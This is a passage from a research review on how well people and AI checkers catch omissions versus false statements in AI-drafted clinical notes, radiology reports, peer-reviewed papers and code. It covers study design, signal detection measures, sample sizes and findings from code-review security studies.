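Both flawed versions leave readers unaware of the fainting, so if reviewers object to one more often than the other, the subject matter can't be the reason. It could be the reason if the study compared a missing side effect with a wrong blood-pressure figure.

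The complete version has to be correct before anyone edits it, or a reviewer who reports a real error in it will seem to raise a false alarm. Even after Fox and colleagues repaired 98 clinician-written notes against the transcripts, 17 still failed the strictest check.

Omitting a fact and falsifying it may not be equally harmful. A false claim that nobody stopped taking the drug, for example, would be more dangerous than leaving the fact out, because it would reassure the doctor. Raters who take no other part in the study should therefore grade the possible harm from each version, and the researchers should keep only pairs in which both versions get the same grade. The raters could use the rubric by Fox and colleagues, which grades an error as critical if the next clinician might act differently because of it, or if it removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk. An error is supporting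 if it only weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. Raters who are unsure between two grades choose the lower one.

Each reviewer should see a document only once, because a second version would show them what had changed. With three documents and three groups of reviewers, the researchers can rotate the versions:

| Reviewers | Document A | Document B | Document C |
|---|---|---|---|
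| Group 1 | Complete | Fact removed | Fact falsified |
| Group 2 | Fact removed | Fact falsified | Complete |
| Group 3 | Fact falsified | Complete | Fact removed |

Every group then reviews every kind of draft, and every document appears in every version, so an unusually careful group or an unusually easy document does not make either kind of error look easier to catch. All groups also need the same access to the source report, since a reviewer without it is unlikely to know that "headaches" is false.

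Tests of AI reviewers can skip the rotation, because a model can review every copy of a paper without remembering the others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers made one clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with errors. Each flawed copy had four errors of different types, and each type was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. The researchers spread the errors across copies because a typical real paper probably has few.

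### False alarms and d'

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, which is why the study includes complete drafts.

A reviewer can raise a false alarm by reporting that a true statement is false or by asking for content that the draft did not need, such as the make of the blood-pressure monitor. The researchers should use the same complete drafts to measure both kinds, but count them separately. Raters who do not know which version a comment came from should decide whether each request for content was reasonable, because a reviewer may point out a real gap that the researchers overlooked.

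Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the two rates into one number. In this theory, each draft gives a reviewer some degree of suspicion that something is missing. Suspicion varies even among complete drafts, because some are terse and the reviewer's attention drifts, but it is higher on average when something is missing. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a level called the criterion.

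Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that a detection rate depends on two things: how readily the person objects, and how well the person can tell the two kinds of draft apart. The measure d' (pronounced "d-prime") is meant to capture only the second. It is the distance between the average suspicion for complete drafts and the average for flawed ones, in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell them apart. The formula is:

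d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If reviewers object to 5% of complete drafts, their criterion is 1.64 standard deviations above the average for complete drafts. If they also object to 30% of the drafts with an omission, the same criterion is 0.52 above the average for those drafts, so the two averages are 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12 apart. If they instead object to 20% of complete drafts, the criterion is 0.84 above the average for complete drafts, and the distance is 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32.

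| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who seldom object | 30% | 5% | 1.12 |
| Reviewers who often object | 30% | 20% | 0.32 |

If the reviewers who seldom object began objecting more often, and their false-alarm rate rose to 20%, the same d' of 1.12 would give them a detection rate of about 61%. So a study that found a rise from 30% to 61% but included no complete drafts can't show whether the reviewers got better at noticing omissions or just objected more often.

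The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of draft. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread "particularly suspect". Researchers can't test it with yes-or-no answers alone, but they can if reviewers also rate how sure they are.

The formula also fails if reviewers raise no false alarms, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of detections and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of drafts of each kind. If reviewers detected 6 of 20 omissions with no false alarms on 20 complete drafts, d' would be about 1.5 after this correction. With two false alarms it would be about 0.7, so a study with only 20 complete drafts can't measure d' well.

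When reviewers comment on drafts, researchers usually count a detection only if the reviewer names the planted flaw, but they count any unneeded demand as a false alarm. A reviewer who makes five comments thus has five chances of a false alarm. This makes d' too low, probably more so for omissions, because a reader can always ask for something else. Researchers can check for this by also asking reviewers whether they would approve the draft as it stands, and scoring the answers the same way for complete and flawed versions.

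### Traps in making the errors

Removing a fact from a note is harder than deleting a sentence. While building a test for AI reviewers, Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, and 55 attempts (44%) failed their checks. In 29 of the failures, some trace of the fact remained. For example, one note still said that the findings "point to a chest-wall origin" after the team had tried to remove that conclusion. In 28, the note no longer read naturally. Some attempts failed for more than one reason, such as also removing another fact.

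If a fact removed from one part of the draft still appears in another, a low detection rate is hard to interpret, because reviewers who report nothing may have seen the fact there. Researchers should list every place where the draft states the fact before they edit it, and report complete and partial removals separately. When they plant a false statement, they should also change every mention of the fact. If the draft mentions fainting twice and they change only one mention to headaches, the draft contradicts itself, and a reviewer can spot the error without opening the source.

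Planted falsehoods may also be cruder than real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first batch was so basic that the AI models found nearly all of the errors, and Litvak made the test harder partly by deleting text. Deletions are reasonable in a test of overall ability, but using them as the difficult errors would bias a comparison between omissions and false statements, because the omissions would be harder to detect by design.

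Severity labels, such as "subtle" and "blatant" in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, do not solve this. They allow comparisons within one type of error, but a subtle mathematical error and a subtle citation error may not be equally hard to find. A better check is to tell a few people which sentence or topic to examine and have them look for each error. If they confirm the false "headaches" and the missing fainting equally easily, any difference in the main study probably comes from how readily reviewers notice each error without being told where to look.

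The two kinds of error should also come from the same production process. In the test by Fox and colleagues, all 202 added or altered facts came from an earlier round of work than most of the omissions. When they counted only the newer omissions, the detection gap between the two kinds of error widened slightly, so mixing the rounds probably did not cause it.

### Traps in what reviewers expect

People who know they are being tested look harder, or at least object more readily. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. They spread these over nine months to keep cancers rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them examined the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed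 12% of the cancers.

False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, which could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the rarity of cancer, which makes people less willing to flag a case, although the two settings also differed in other ways. Calculated from their figures, d' was about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the test, so the radiologists may have become somewhat better at telling the cases apart as well as more willing to flag them.

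In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) ran two laboratory experiments on adding known test cases to screening work, and compared this with having two people read each case. The added cases shifted the criterion, but neither experiment gave convincing evidence that they raised d'.

Reviewers' expectation of errors matters most if it affects their detection of omissions and false statements differently. In the flight simulations, training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Similarly, warning reviewers that drafts contain errors might make them check each figure but not look for missing information. The study would then find a larger gap between the two detection rates than exists in ordinary work.

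The remedy is to keep flawed drafts rare, but the study then needs many more drafts, as the sample-size calculation below shows. The study also has to briefly deceive professionals during real work, so researchers have to stop the false drafts from reaching anyone who might act on them. Evans and colleagues kept the added cases out of the official records.

### Traps in the question

A reviewer asked "What is wrong with this draft?" may reasonably not mention what is missing, because the wording excludes omissions. This also happens outside experiments. Fox and colleagues' company had instructed one of its own AI checkers that omissions were not errors.

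The question "Is anything wrong or missing?" covers both false statements and omissions, but it tells reviewers to look for omissions, which few people are told when they sign a note. A neutral question, such as "What would you change before approving this?", is closer to normal work. Researchers with enough reviewers could ask some the neutral question and others the explicit one. The neutral question would measure what reviewers notice without help, and the difference between the groups would show how much the explicit question helps.

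### Who decides which absences matter

Researchers may plant an omission that they consider serious but reviewers consider trivial. In *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), radiologists compared 300 altered reports on body scans with the originals. An AI model had planted up to seven errors in each report, all intended to be clinically significant. The radiologists, who did not know what the model had planted, logged 1,582 errors of all kinds, including false findings and changes in certainty, and rated only 29% of them as significant.

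Corbière and colleagues also give a workable rule for judging missing statements in radiology reports. A report may leave out a routine normal finding, because hospitals differ in how many they include. But the finding is essential if it answers the question that prompted the scan. For example, if a doctor orders a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lung, a report without "no pulmonary embolism" has a critical omission.

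Even with such rules, raters will disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether possible documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers can limit the effect of this disagreement by using only facts that several raters independently call essential, but the result then applies to clear omissions and is weak evidence about the many borderline ones in real drafts.

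### How many judgements a study needs

Suppose reviewers really detect 30% of omissions and 40% of false statements. Researchers usually want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a difference that exists, and accept a 5% risk of finding one that does not. For two rates, p₁ and p₂, with an average of p, the number of judgements needed for each kind of error is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

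The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 30% and 40%, the two terms in the square brackets are about 1.32 and 0.56. Their sum squared is about 3.56, and dividing by 0.1² gives 356 judgements for each kind of error. The number changes quickly with the size of the difference:

| Detection rates to tell apart | Judgements per kind of error |
|---|---|
| 30% and 35% | 1,377 |
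| 30% and 40% | 356 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 |

These totals do not include the complete drafts. They are also correct only if every judgement is independent, and judgements by the same reviewer are not. Suppose one set of reviewers judges omissions and another judges false statements, with ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.1 between any two judgements by the same person. The researchers then need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 676 per kind of error. If every reviewer judges both kinds, as in the rotated design, differences in how careful reviewers are largely cancel out, so the increase is smaller.

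Reusing the same drafts creates a similar problem, because 356 judgements of four omissions mostly measure how noticeable those four omissions were. Fox and colleagues had an AI reviewer check the same notes three times. When they treated the three passes as separate evidence, the gap between how often it flagged flawed notes and how often it flagged complete ones was about three standard errors, which would normally count as a clear result. When they counted each note once, the gap fell to between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, too small to be clear.

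A small study can rule out little. With 40 judgements per kind of error, researchers would have only about a 15% chance of detecting a true difference between detection rates of 30% and 40%. If reviewers found 12 of 40 omissions and 12 of 40 false statements, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 20 points in either direction. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a study is therefore compatible with reviewers noticing false statements far more often than omissions, or far less often. Finding none of five omissions is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 43%.

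Keeping errors rare means that a study needs many more reviews. If one draft in 20 has a planted error, getting the 712 judgements needed for both kinds of error takes 14,240 reviews. Few studies could collect that many, so most will probably use a higher share of flawed drafts and overestimate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work.

### Planted errors and errors found by a panel

Instead of planting errors, researchers can have a panel search real AI drafts for errors and then check which of them ordinary reviewers caught. This avoids artificial errors, but it leaves out any errors the panel misses.

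This is a particular problem for omissions. In the audit of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues, the AI reviewers upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Most of the difference seems to come from importance, because the reviewers upheld omissions about as often as other errors (15.3% against 15.7%) among candidates they rated highly important. Still, a panel like this would give researchers a sample with few omissions, most of them obvious.

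Hindsight can distort the count too. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of cancers radiologists missed on earlier mammograms range from 10% to 35%, and depend on whether the person looking back knows the woman later had cancer. A panel that knows a patient later fainted would probably be quicker to call a missing mention of fainting an error.

Planted errors avoid these problems, but may be easier to find than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested both on a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it rates as doubtful. Its AI-based checks led it to withhold 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, depending on the type of error, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the underlying model had produced itself. The figures for planted errors are also inflated, because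 the system withheld more than a third of the unchanged correct answers.

Natural drafts can also differ from planted ones in how many errors they contain. An AI checker that Fox and colleagues built flagged an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 in their planted set. A reviewer who finds one omission may stop looking, and a study with one error per draft can't measure that. Real notes that a panel has cleared are also poor substitutes for complete drafts. They may still have omissions, and reviewers who caught these would be wrongly scored as raising false alarms.

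Researchers can use planted errors and errors already in a text for different purposes. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI tool that looks for mistakes in research papers, used 90 planted mistakes to measure how many the tool found. To measure how often the tool's complaints were right, people checked all 316 it made about 60 unaltered papers.

A study of human reviewers could also start with errors that an AI model really made. The researchers would take an AI draft that left out the fainting, add the fact to make the complete version, and then falsify that fact to make the third version. The false statement would still be artificial, so the researchers would need to start other sets from false statements that a model really made and remove the fact from those.

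## Experiments in which people check AI-drafted text

In several experiments in this section, people reviewed text that contained both omissions and mistakes, and the researchers counted how many of each the reviewers caught. Only one of these experiments used AI-drafted messages, and it tested just four errors. None of the experiments in this section follows the full design described above, in which researchers remove a fact from some copies of a draft and falsify the same fact in others.

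### Doctors editing replies to patients

Many patients message their doctors through a website or app called a patient portal. More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians handle these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in the drafts. It is a separate study from the scribe audit by Biro and colleagues. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors in four of the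 replies. Those four replies:

- misspelled the name of a medicine
- gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The misspelling and the outdated vaccine advice are mistakes. The other two replies are closer to omissions, because they left out the urgent warning the patient needed.

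According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error. Only one physician fixed all four. Fox and colleagues report that physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. If there were two errors of each type, the counts for each error mean that physicians caught 10 to 14 out of a possible 40 per type, so the two detection rates can't have differed by more than 10 percentage points.

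Careless approval explains only some of the missed errors. For each faulty reply, 65% to 75% of the physicians left the error in, while 35% to 45% sent the reply without any edits. At least a fifth of the physicians therefore edited the reply and still missed the error.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Medical Economics lists other explanations, including burnout and confirmation bias, the tendency to accept an answer that fits what one already believes. None of these explanations shows why physicians would overlook omissions and mistakes equally often.

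The four errors also differed in what a doctor needed to notice them. A doctor can see a misspelled medicine name from the draft alone, but has to know the current guidance to reject old vaccine advice. For the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, the evidence was in the patient's message, next to the draft, and the doctor had to recognise what it meant. Some physicians may also have noticed the misspelling and left it because the patient would understand the word, which would make mistakes look harder to notice than they are.

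The ketoacidosis reply also combined an omission with a mistake, leaving out the warning and giving the parent a wrong explanation. A physician could therefore object to the words "stomach bug" without first thinking of what was missing. Even so, only five of the 20 physicians flagged it, and they missed no other error more often. An omission that leaves nothing questionable in the text, such as the fainting left out of the blood-pressure summary, could well be harder to catch, but the experiment included no clear case of one.

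### Radiologists proofreading reports

Two studies of radiology reports tested more errors. People wrote the reports, so automation bias is not a factor, but the task of finding errors in a finished text is similar. A radiology report usually has a findings section, which describes what the scan shows, and a shorter impression section, which gives the conclusion.

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 radiologists look for errors in 100 Chinese emergency reports. Clinical experts had planted 64 errors in 50 of the reports, at most two in each. Twelve were omissions, eight were insertions of wrong words, and 18 were errors of position, such as confusing left with right. The rest were spelling errors or slips such as a wrong unit.

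The radiologists caught 89 of 144 omissions (61.8%), almost the same rate as for insertions (60 of 96, or 62.5%). They did better on errors of position, catching 158 of 216 (73.1%). Individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions.

Experience made a bigger difference than the type of error. The four senior radiologists caught 75% of the omissions and 88% of the insertions, while the four residents caught 44% and 41%. None of the 12 raised a false alarm on more than 8% of the reports, so the high scores did not come from flagging everything.

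Many of these omissions are unlike a fact missing from an AI summary. In one of the study's examples, a report reads "fracture" instead of "no fracture". The missing word makes the statement false, so this is a mistake under the definitions used for AI drafts. In another example, the findings describe fluid in the patient's sinuses, but the impression reads "Normal study". A careful reader can spot that omission by comparing two parts of the same page.

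Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, used real errors instead of planted ones. They collected reports that someone had later changed, according to a hospital's records, and worked out what had been wrong with them. Eight people then read 200 reports, half of which contained errors, 120 in total. Four readers were radiologists, two were doctors from other specialties, and two were not doctors.

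Across the four radiologists, the detection rate was 73% for omissions, 78% for wrongly added words, 79% for semantic errors (wording that gives the wrong meaning) and 91% for errors of location. Omissions were therefore caught least often, but the rate was only five or six points lower than for added words and semantic errors. Individual radiologists differed by more than that, with one junior radiologist catching 56% of the omissions and the other 88%.

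The two readers who were not doctors did far worse with omissions, catching 19% of them, compared with 32% of the added words and 48% of both the semantic and the location errors. They also raised false alarms on 17% of the error-free reports, while the radiologists' averages were 0% and 1%. Their trouble with omissions fits the explanation that people have to think of a missing item before they can look for it, since a layperson doesn't know what a radiologist would normally mention. But two people are too few to establish this, and one found 10 of the 32 omissions while the other found two.

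The sample probably makes omissions look easier to catch than they are. Every report came from the hospital's record of changes, so omissions that nobody had noticed were much less likely to be included. Zhou and colleagues also excluded reports whose errors could be confirmed only by looking at the scan again. That removed cases in which a radiologist saw something on the scan but left it out of the report entirely, which are the closest equivalent to an AI summary leaving out a side effect.

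### Reading with the original alongside

Reviewers of AI summaries could often look at the source, and some studies showed it to them. In the body-scan experiment by Corbière and colleagues, two radiologists compared each altered report with the original, so together they had 2,144 chances to report one of the 1,072 planted errors. They logged 1,582 errors, so they missed at least a quarter of those chances, unless they counted several errors as one.

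This dataset uses the radiologists' own notes as the answer key, so it gives no separate detection rates for omissions and mistakes. It does show how closely two radiologists agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.82 on how many invented findings each altered report contained, but only 0.66 on how many findings it had left out. Both had the same pair of documents, so when they disagreed about what was missing, either one had overlooked something or they had different ideas of what matters. The estimate for omissions is rough, because the number of omissions varied between the altered reports for only 33 of the 100 patients.

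Omissions can also take more reading to confirm. In one check by Fox and colleagues, a physician was asked to judge whether ten suspected omissions were real, and for most of them saw only the relevant part of the note. The physician could not decide on two, and commented that judging one required more of the note. A reviewer can confirm that a statement about a patient's allergies is false by comparing one line of the note with one line of the transcript, but an allergy missing from one section of the note might be recorded in another.

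Fox and colleagues cite two studies whose percentages can't be compared directly. In one, clinicians with the source alongside caught 50.4% of omissions. In the other, two physicians judged whether medical texts contained a wrong statement, and one was right 81% of the time and the other 69%. The 81% and 69% include error-free texts that the physicians correctly passed, while the 50.4% counts only omissions caught. The physicians also had no source to consult, so they had to rely on medical knowledge.

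### Planted flaws in peer review

Peer reviewers do a similar job when they check human-written scientific papers before a journal publishes them. They normally see only the manuscript, like someone who checks an AI summary without opening the source.

In the best-known experiment, Schroter and colleagues (2008) added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials that had already passed peer review. More than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, took part, with 418 to 522 reading each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about problems in academic publishing, the reviewers found on average between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%). *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives the average as 2.6.

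These averages combine all nine errors, so they can't show whether reviewers found wrong information more often than missing information. The sample is large enough to test this, since more than 400 people read each paper and the calculation in the previous section required 356 judgements of each kind to distinguish detection rates of 30% and 40%. Sorting the nine errors into flaws visible in the text and details the paper should have given would allow a fair comparison, although nine errors is a small sample of the ways a paper can be wrong.

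*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites research in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. A reporting deficiency is typically an omission of a detail that the paper should give, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. A fifth is lower than the 29% to 33% that Schroter and colleagues found for major errors.

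The difference is weak evidence that omissions are harder to notice. Schroter and colleagues chose their major errors to be serious, while the reporting deficiencies occurred naturally, and reviewers must have seen some that they thought too minor to mention in their comments.

### Do people miss both kinds equally?

| Reviewers | What they could check against | Omissions caught | False statements caught |
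|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues: 20 primary care physicians | The patient's message | About 25% to 33% | About 25% to 33% |
| Shen and colleagues: 12 radiologists | The rest of the report | 62% | 63% of insertions, 73% of errors of position |
| Zhou and colleagues: four radiologists | The rest of the report | 73% | 78% of additions, 79% of semantic errors, 91% of errors of location |
| Zhou and colleagues: two other doctors | The rest of the report | 63% | 55% of additions, 61% of semantic errors, 88% of errors of location |
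| Zhou and colleagues: two people who were not doctors | The rest of the report | 19% | 32% of additions, 48% of semantic errors, 48% of errors of location |
| Schroter and colleagues: more than 600 peer reviewers | The rest of the paper | 29% to 33% of major errors, types combined | Included in the same figure |
| Peer reviewers of randomised trials | The rest of the paper | 20% of reporting deficiencies | Not measured |

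Fox and colleagues conclude from the study of patient messages that people miss omissions, but no more often than they miss other errors. They call the comparison indicative only, and the small sample justifies that caution. With 40 judgements for each type of error, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and the true uncertainty is greater because those judgements concerned only two errors of each type.

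The opposite claim is also common. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, states that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. It also cites evidence that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a much better result than the physicians achieved with patient messages. One possible reason is that many speech-recognition errors are wrong words, which the doctor can see on the page, but the two tasks differ in so many other ways that this is a guess.

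Whether omissions look harder to catch depends on which mistakes researchers compare them with. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the detection rate for omissions was level with the rate for insertions but 11 points below the rate for errors of position. Errors of position are easy to catch in a radiology report because "left" in one section contradicts "right" in another. A false figure in an AI summary usually contradicts nothing else there, so a reviewer without the source might miss it as often as an omission. Treating errors of position as typical mistakes would therefore exaggerate how much harder omissions are to catch.

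Without them, the gap among radiologists in the study by Zhou and colleagues is small, and the study has too few judgements to confirm it. By the formula in the previous section, distinguishing detection rates of 73% and 78% takes about 1,160 independent judgements of each kind of error. The four radiologists made 128 judgements of omissions, all about the same 32 errors. The direction of the gap is also inconsistent, since the two doctors from other specialties caught more omissions than additions.

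The results so far are consistent with professionals noticing omissions in their own field as often as mistakes, or slightly less often. They give little support to the idea that professionals notice most mistakes and hardly any omissions. The evidence for a large gap is stronger for readers without expert knowledge, but it is based on two people.

These findings all concern omissions that left some clue in the text the reviewer saw. None of the experiments compared how often people notice that an AI summary omits a fact with how often they notice that it misstates the same fact, when the source is in another file. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice that a note is missing the main statement of a fact but still mentions the fact elsewhere.

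Even if reviewers catch omissions and mistakes at the same rate, more omissions may get through, because AI drafts may contain more of them. In the scribe audit by Draper and colleagues, omissions made up about 84 of every 100 errors. If doctors caught a third of each kind, as the physicians did with the patient messages, about 56 omissions and 11 mistakes would remain in the approved notes.

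## Code review experiments and project records

Many software teams have a second programmer review each change to a program before it goes live. Researchers have run experiments on these reviewers, and projects keep records of review comments and of faults found later. Programmers who had a written specification to check against found omissions about as often as mistakes. Programmers were much worse at finding a missing security check that no specification mentioned, though project records suggest that they catch some other kinds of omission well.

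### Reading code against a specification

Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing The Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 32 professional programmers and 42 students to look for faults in programs of 145 to 365 lines. The four programs contained 10 omissions and 24 mistakes, many of them made by the original programmers. For example, a database program failed to check that every record had a unique key (an omission), and a plotting program mislabelled its axes (a mistake).

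Each participant used three methods, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out what each part of the program did without running it, then compared their description with the specification. In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification and ran the program. In structural testing, they looked at the code and chose inputs that would make every line run. They saw the specification only after running the program, when they judged the output.

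| Method | Average share of omissions found | Average share of mistakes found |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 56% | 54% |
| Functional testing | 61% | 54% |
| Structural testing | 39% | 44% |

Structural testing found significantly fewer omissions than the other two methods, and 44% of the people using it found none in their program. Its testers work from the code that exists, so they have no reason to try an input that the code should handle but doesn't. Code readers found omissions and mistakes at nearly the same rate, which fits the idea that readers with a full list of requirements can recognise a gap without having to think of it on their own.

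Testers also overlooked visible symptoms of omissions and mistakes at similar rates. On average, 18.5% of the omissions and about 20% of the mistakes showed up in a tester's output, but the tester did not report them.

Ten omissions is a small sample, and the specification made the task easier than many real reviews. Every fault was a departure from the specification, so participants never had to think of a requirement that its writer had forgotten, as reviewers often must to catch a missing security check.

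### A missing check and a famous attack

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested whether reviewers notice a missing check. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years' experience as professional developers, and asked them to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. They did not tell the participants that the study was about security.

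Each person got one of two versions at random. One was open to SQL injection because it pasted an employee number straight into a database command. The other let employees buy extra days of holiday but never checked that the number of days was positive, so someone who "bought" minus five days would receive money instead of paying it. Both flaws come from failing to check what the user typed, but only the SQL version has a line that looks dangerous to anyone who knows the attack.

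After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked number of days (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

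The warning helped 46% of the people who had missed the SQL injection, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number. A general warning seems to work when reviewers already know a pattern to look for. Eight of the people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken a different bug for the vulnerability.

The researchers had planted that other bug in both versions to check that people were paying attention. It made the program fail in an unusual case, and 56% of the people reviewing the holiday version found it. Carelessness alone therefore doesn't explain the low rate for the missing check.

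The experiment doesn't show whether the SQL injection was easier to find because it was visible or because it was well known. The reason reviewers gave most often for catching it was that it is common and easy to notice, and textbooks use it as a standard example. A fairer test of omissions against mistakes would compare the missing check with a visible flaw that is no better known. Braz and colleagues also gave every reviewer flawed code, so the study has no false-alarm rate.

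Still, the contrast with code readers in the 1980s is large, and the specification may explain part of it. The comments above the holiday function described the number of days but did not say that it had to be positive, so reviewers had to supply that rule themselves.

### Which security defects escaped at Chromium OS

Project records let researchers study hundreds of real flaws instead of the few planted in an experiment. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebooks. From 404,878 code reviews between 2011 and 2019, they identified 516 in which a reviewer caught a security defect. They also traced 374 reviews in which a reviewer approved a change containing a security defect that someone found later.

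The table shows eight of their 15 categories. The second column roughly indicates whether the fault is usually an omission or a mistake.

| Security defect | Usual kind of fault | Caught in review | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | Wrong | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource, such as memory | Usually absent | 71 | 4 |
| Incorrect calculation | Wrong | 65 | 17 |
| Failure to handle exceptional conditions | Usually absent | 58 | 22 |
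| Improper access control | Absent or wrong | 8 | 58 |
| Improper input validation | Absent or wrong | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after releasing it | Wrong | 3 | 62 |
| Incorrect type conversion | Wrong | 1 | 16 |

Reviewers usually failed to notice missing checks on users and their input. They caught 17 of the 147 defects in access control and input validation. But they caught 129 of the 155 defects that involved unreleased resources or unhandled conditions, which are also mostly omissions. They also nearly always missed some plain mistakes, such as converting a value to the wrong type.

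Paul and colleagues explain the pattern by how much code a reviewer has to understand. Reviewers tended to catch defects they could recognise from a few lines, and to miss those that required running the program or knowing how distant parts of it fit together. If a programmer opens a file and forgets to close it, a reviewer can usually see the mistake in one place, but whether a function needs a permission check depends on who can reach it, and the answer may be in another file. Similarly, in the security benchmarks, AI models were better at including checks when nearby code showed they were needed.

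The counts are not detection rates, because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways. They found the caught defects by searching review comments for 105 words such as "overflow", "leak" and "permission", and took the escaped ones from the project's list of fixed security bugs. The search could have missed a reviewer who caught a missing permission check by writing "who can call this?" Undiscovered defects are in neither group, and may well include many missing checks, since a program that lacks a check can run for years without crashing.

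Omissions were awkward to trace even after someone had fixed them. Researchers normally find the change that introduced a defect by looking up the last edit to the faulty lines. When the fix only added code, there were no faulty lines, so Paul and colleagues looked up the lines just before and after the addition.

Paul and colleagues also compared the circumstances of the reviews. Reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change touched more directories, and more likely to catch one when the change was meant to fix a bug, perhaps because they read bug fixes more warily. Reviewers who had done more reviews on the project were less likely to catch the defect. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue, haste or a lack of specialist skill as explanations, but did not test them.

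### What reviewers comment on

Security takes up little of a typical review. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) recorded nine review meetings at an engineering software company and collected the reports of 23 student reviews. About 75% of the defects reviewers raised did not affect what the program did. They concerned unclear names, missing or wrong comments, layout, duplicated code and other problems that make a program harder to maintain. Defects that could make the program fail made up about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students.

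Some of the remaining findings were omissions. Reviewers asked for missing checks on values and for missing comments, though missing comments are harmless to the user. At the company, they occasionally noticed that a feature was incomplete and would not work in every situation. So reviewers can point out omissions without any special prompt.

These proportions do not show what reviewers overlooked. The programmers had already tested the code, so they had probably removed many of the faults that affect how it runs. But reviewers who focus on names and layout may think less about what an attacker could do. Several participants in the study by Braz and colleagues said this was why they missed the flaw at first, and the paper cites research in which only about 1% of review comments on the Chromium browser project concerned possible security flaws.

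Reviewers seem to raise similar issues when AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study in which Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on AI agents' proposed changes into 12 themes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research on such comments and lists documentation, restructuring, coding style, testing and security as common concerns.

### Who reviews code from AI agents

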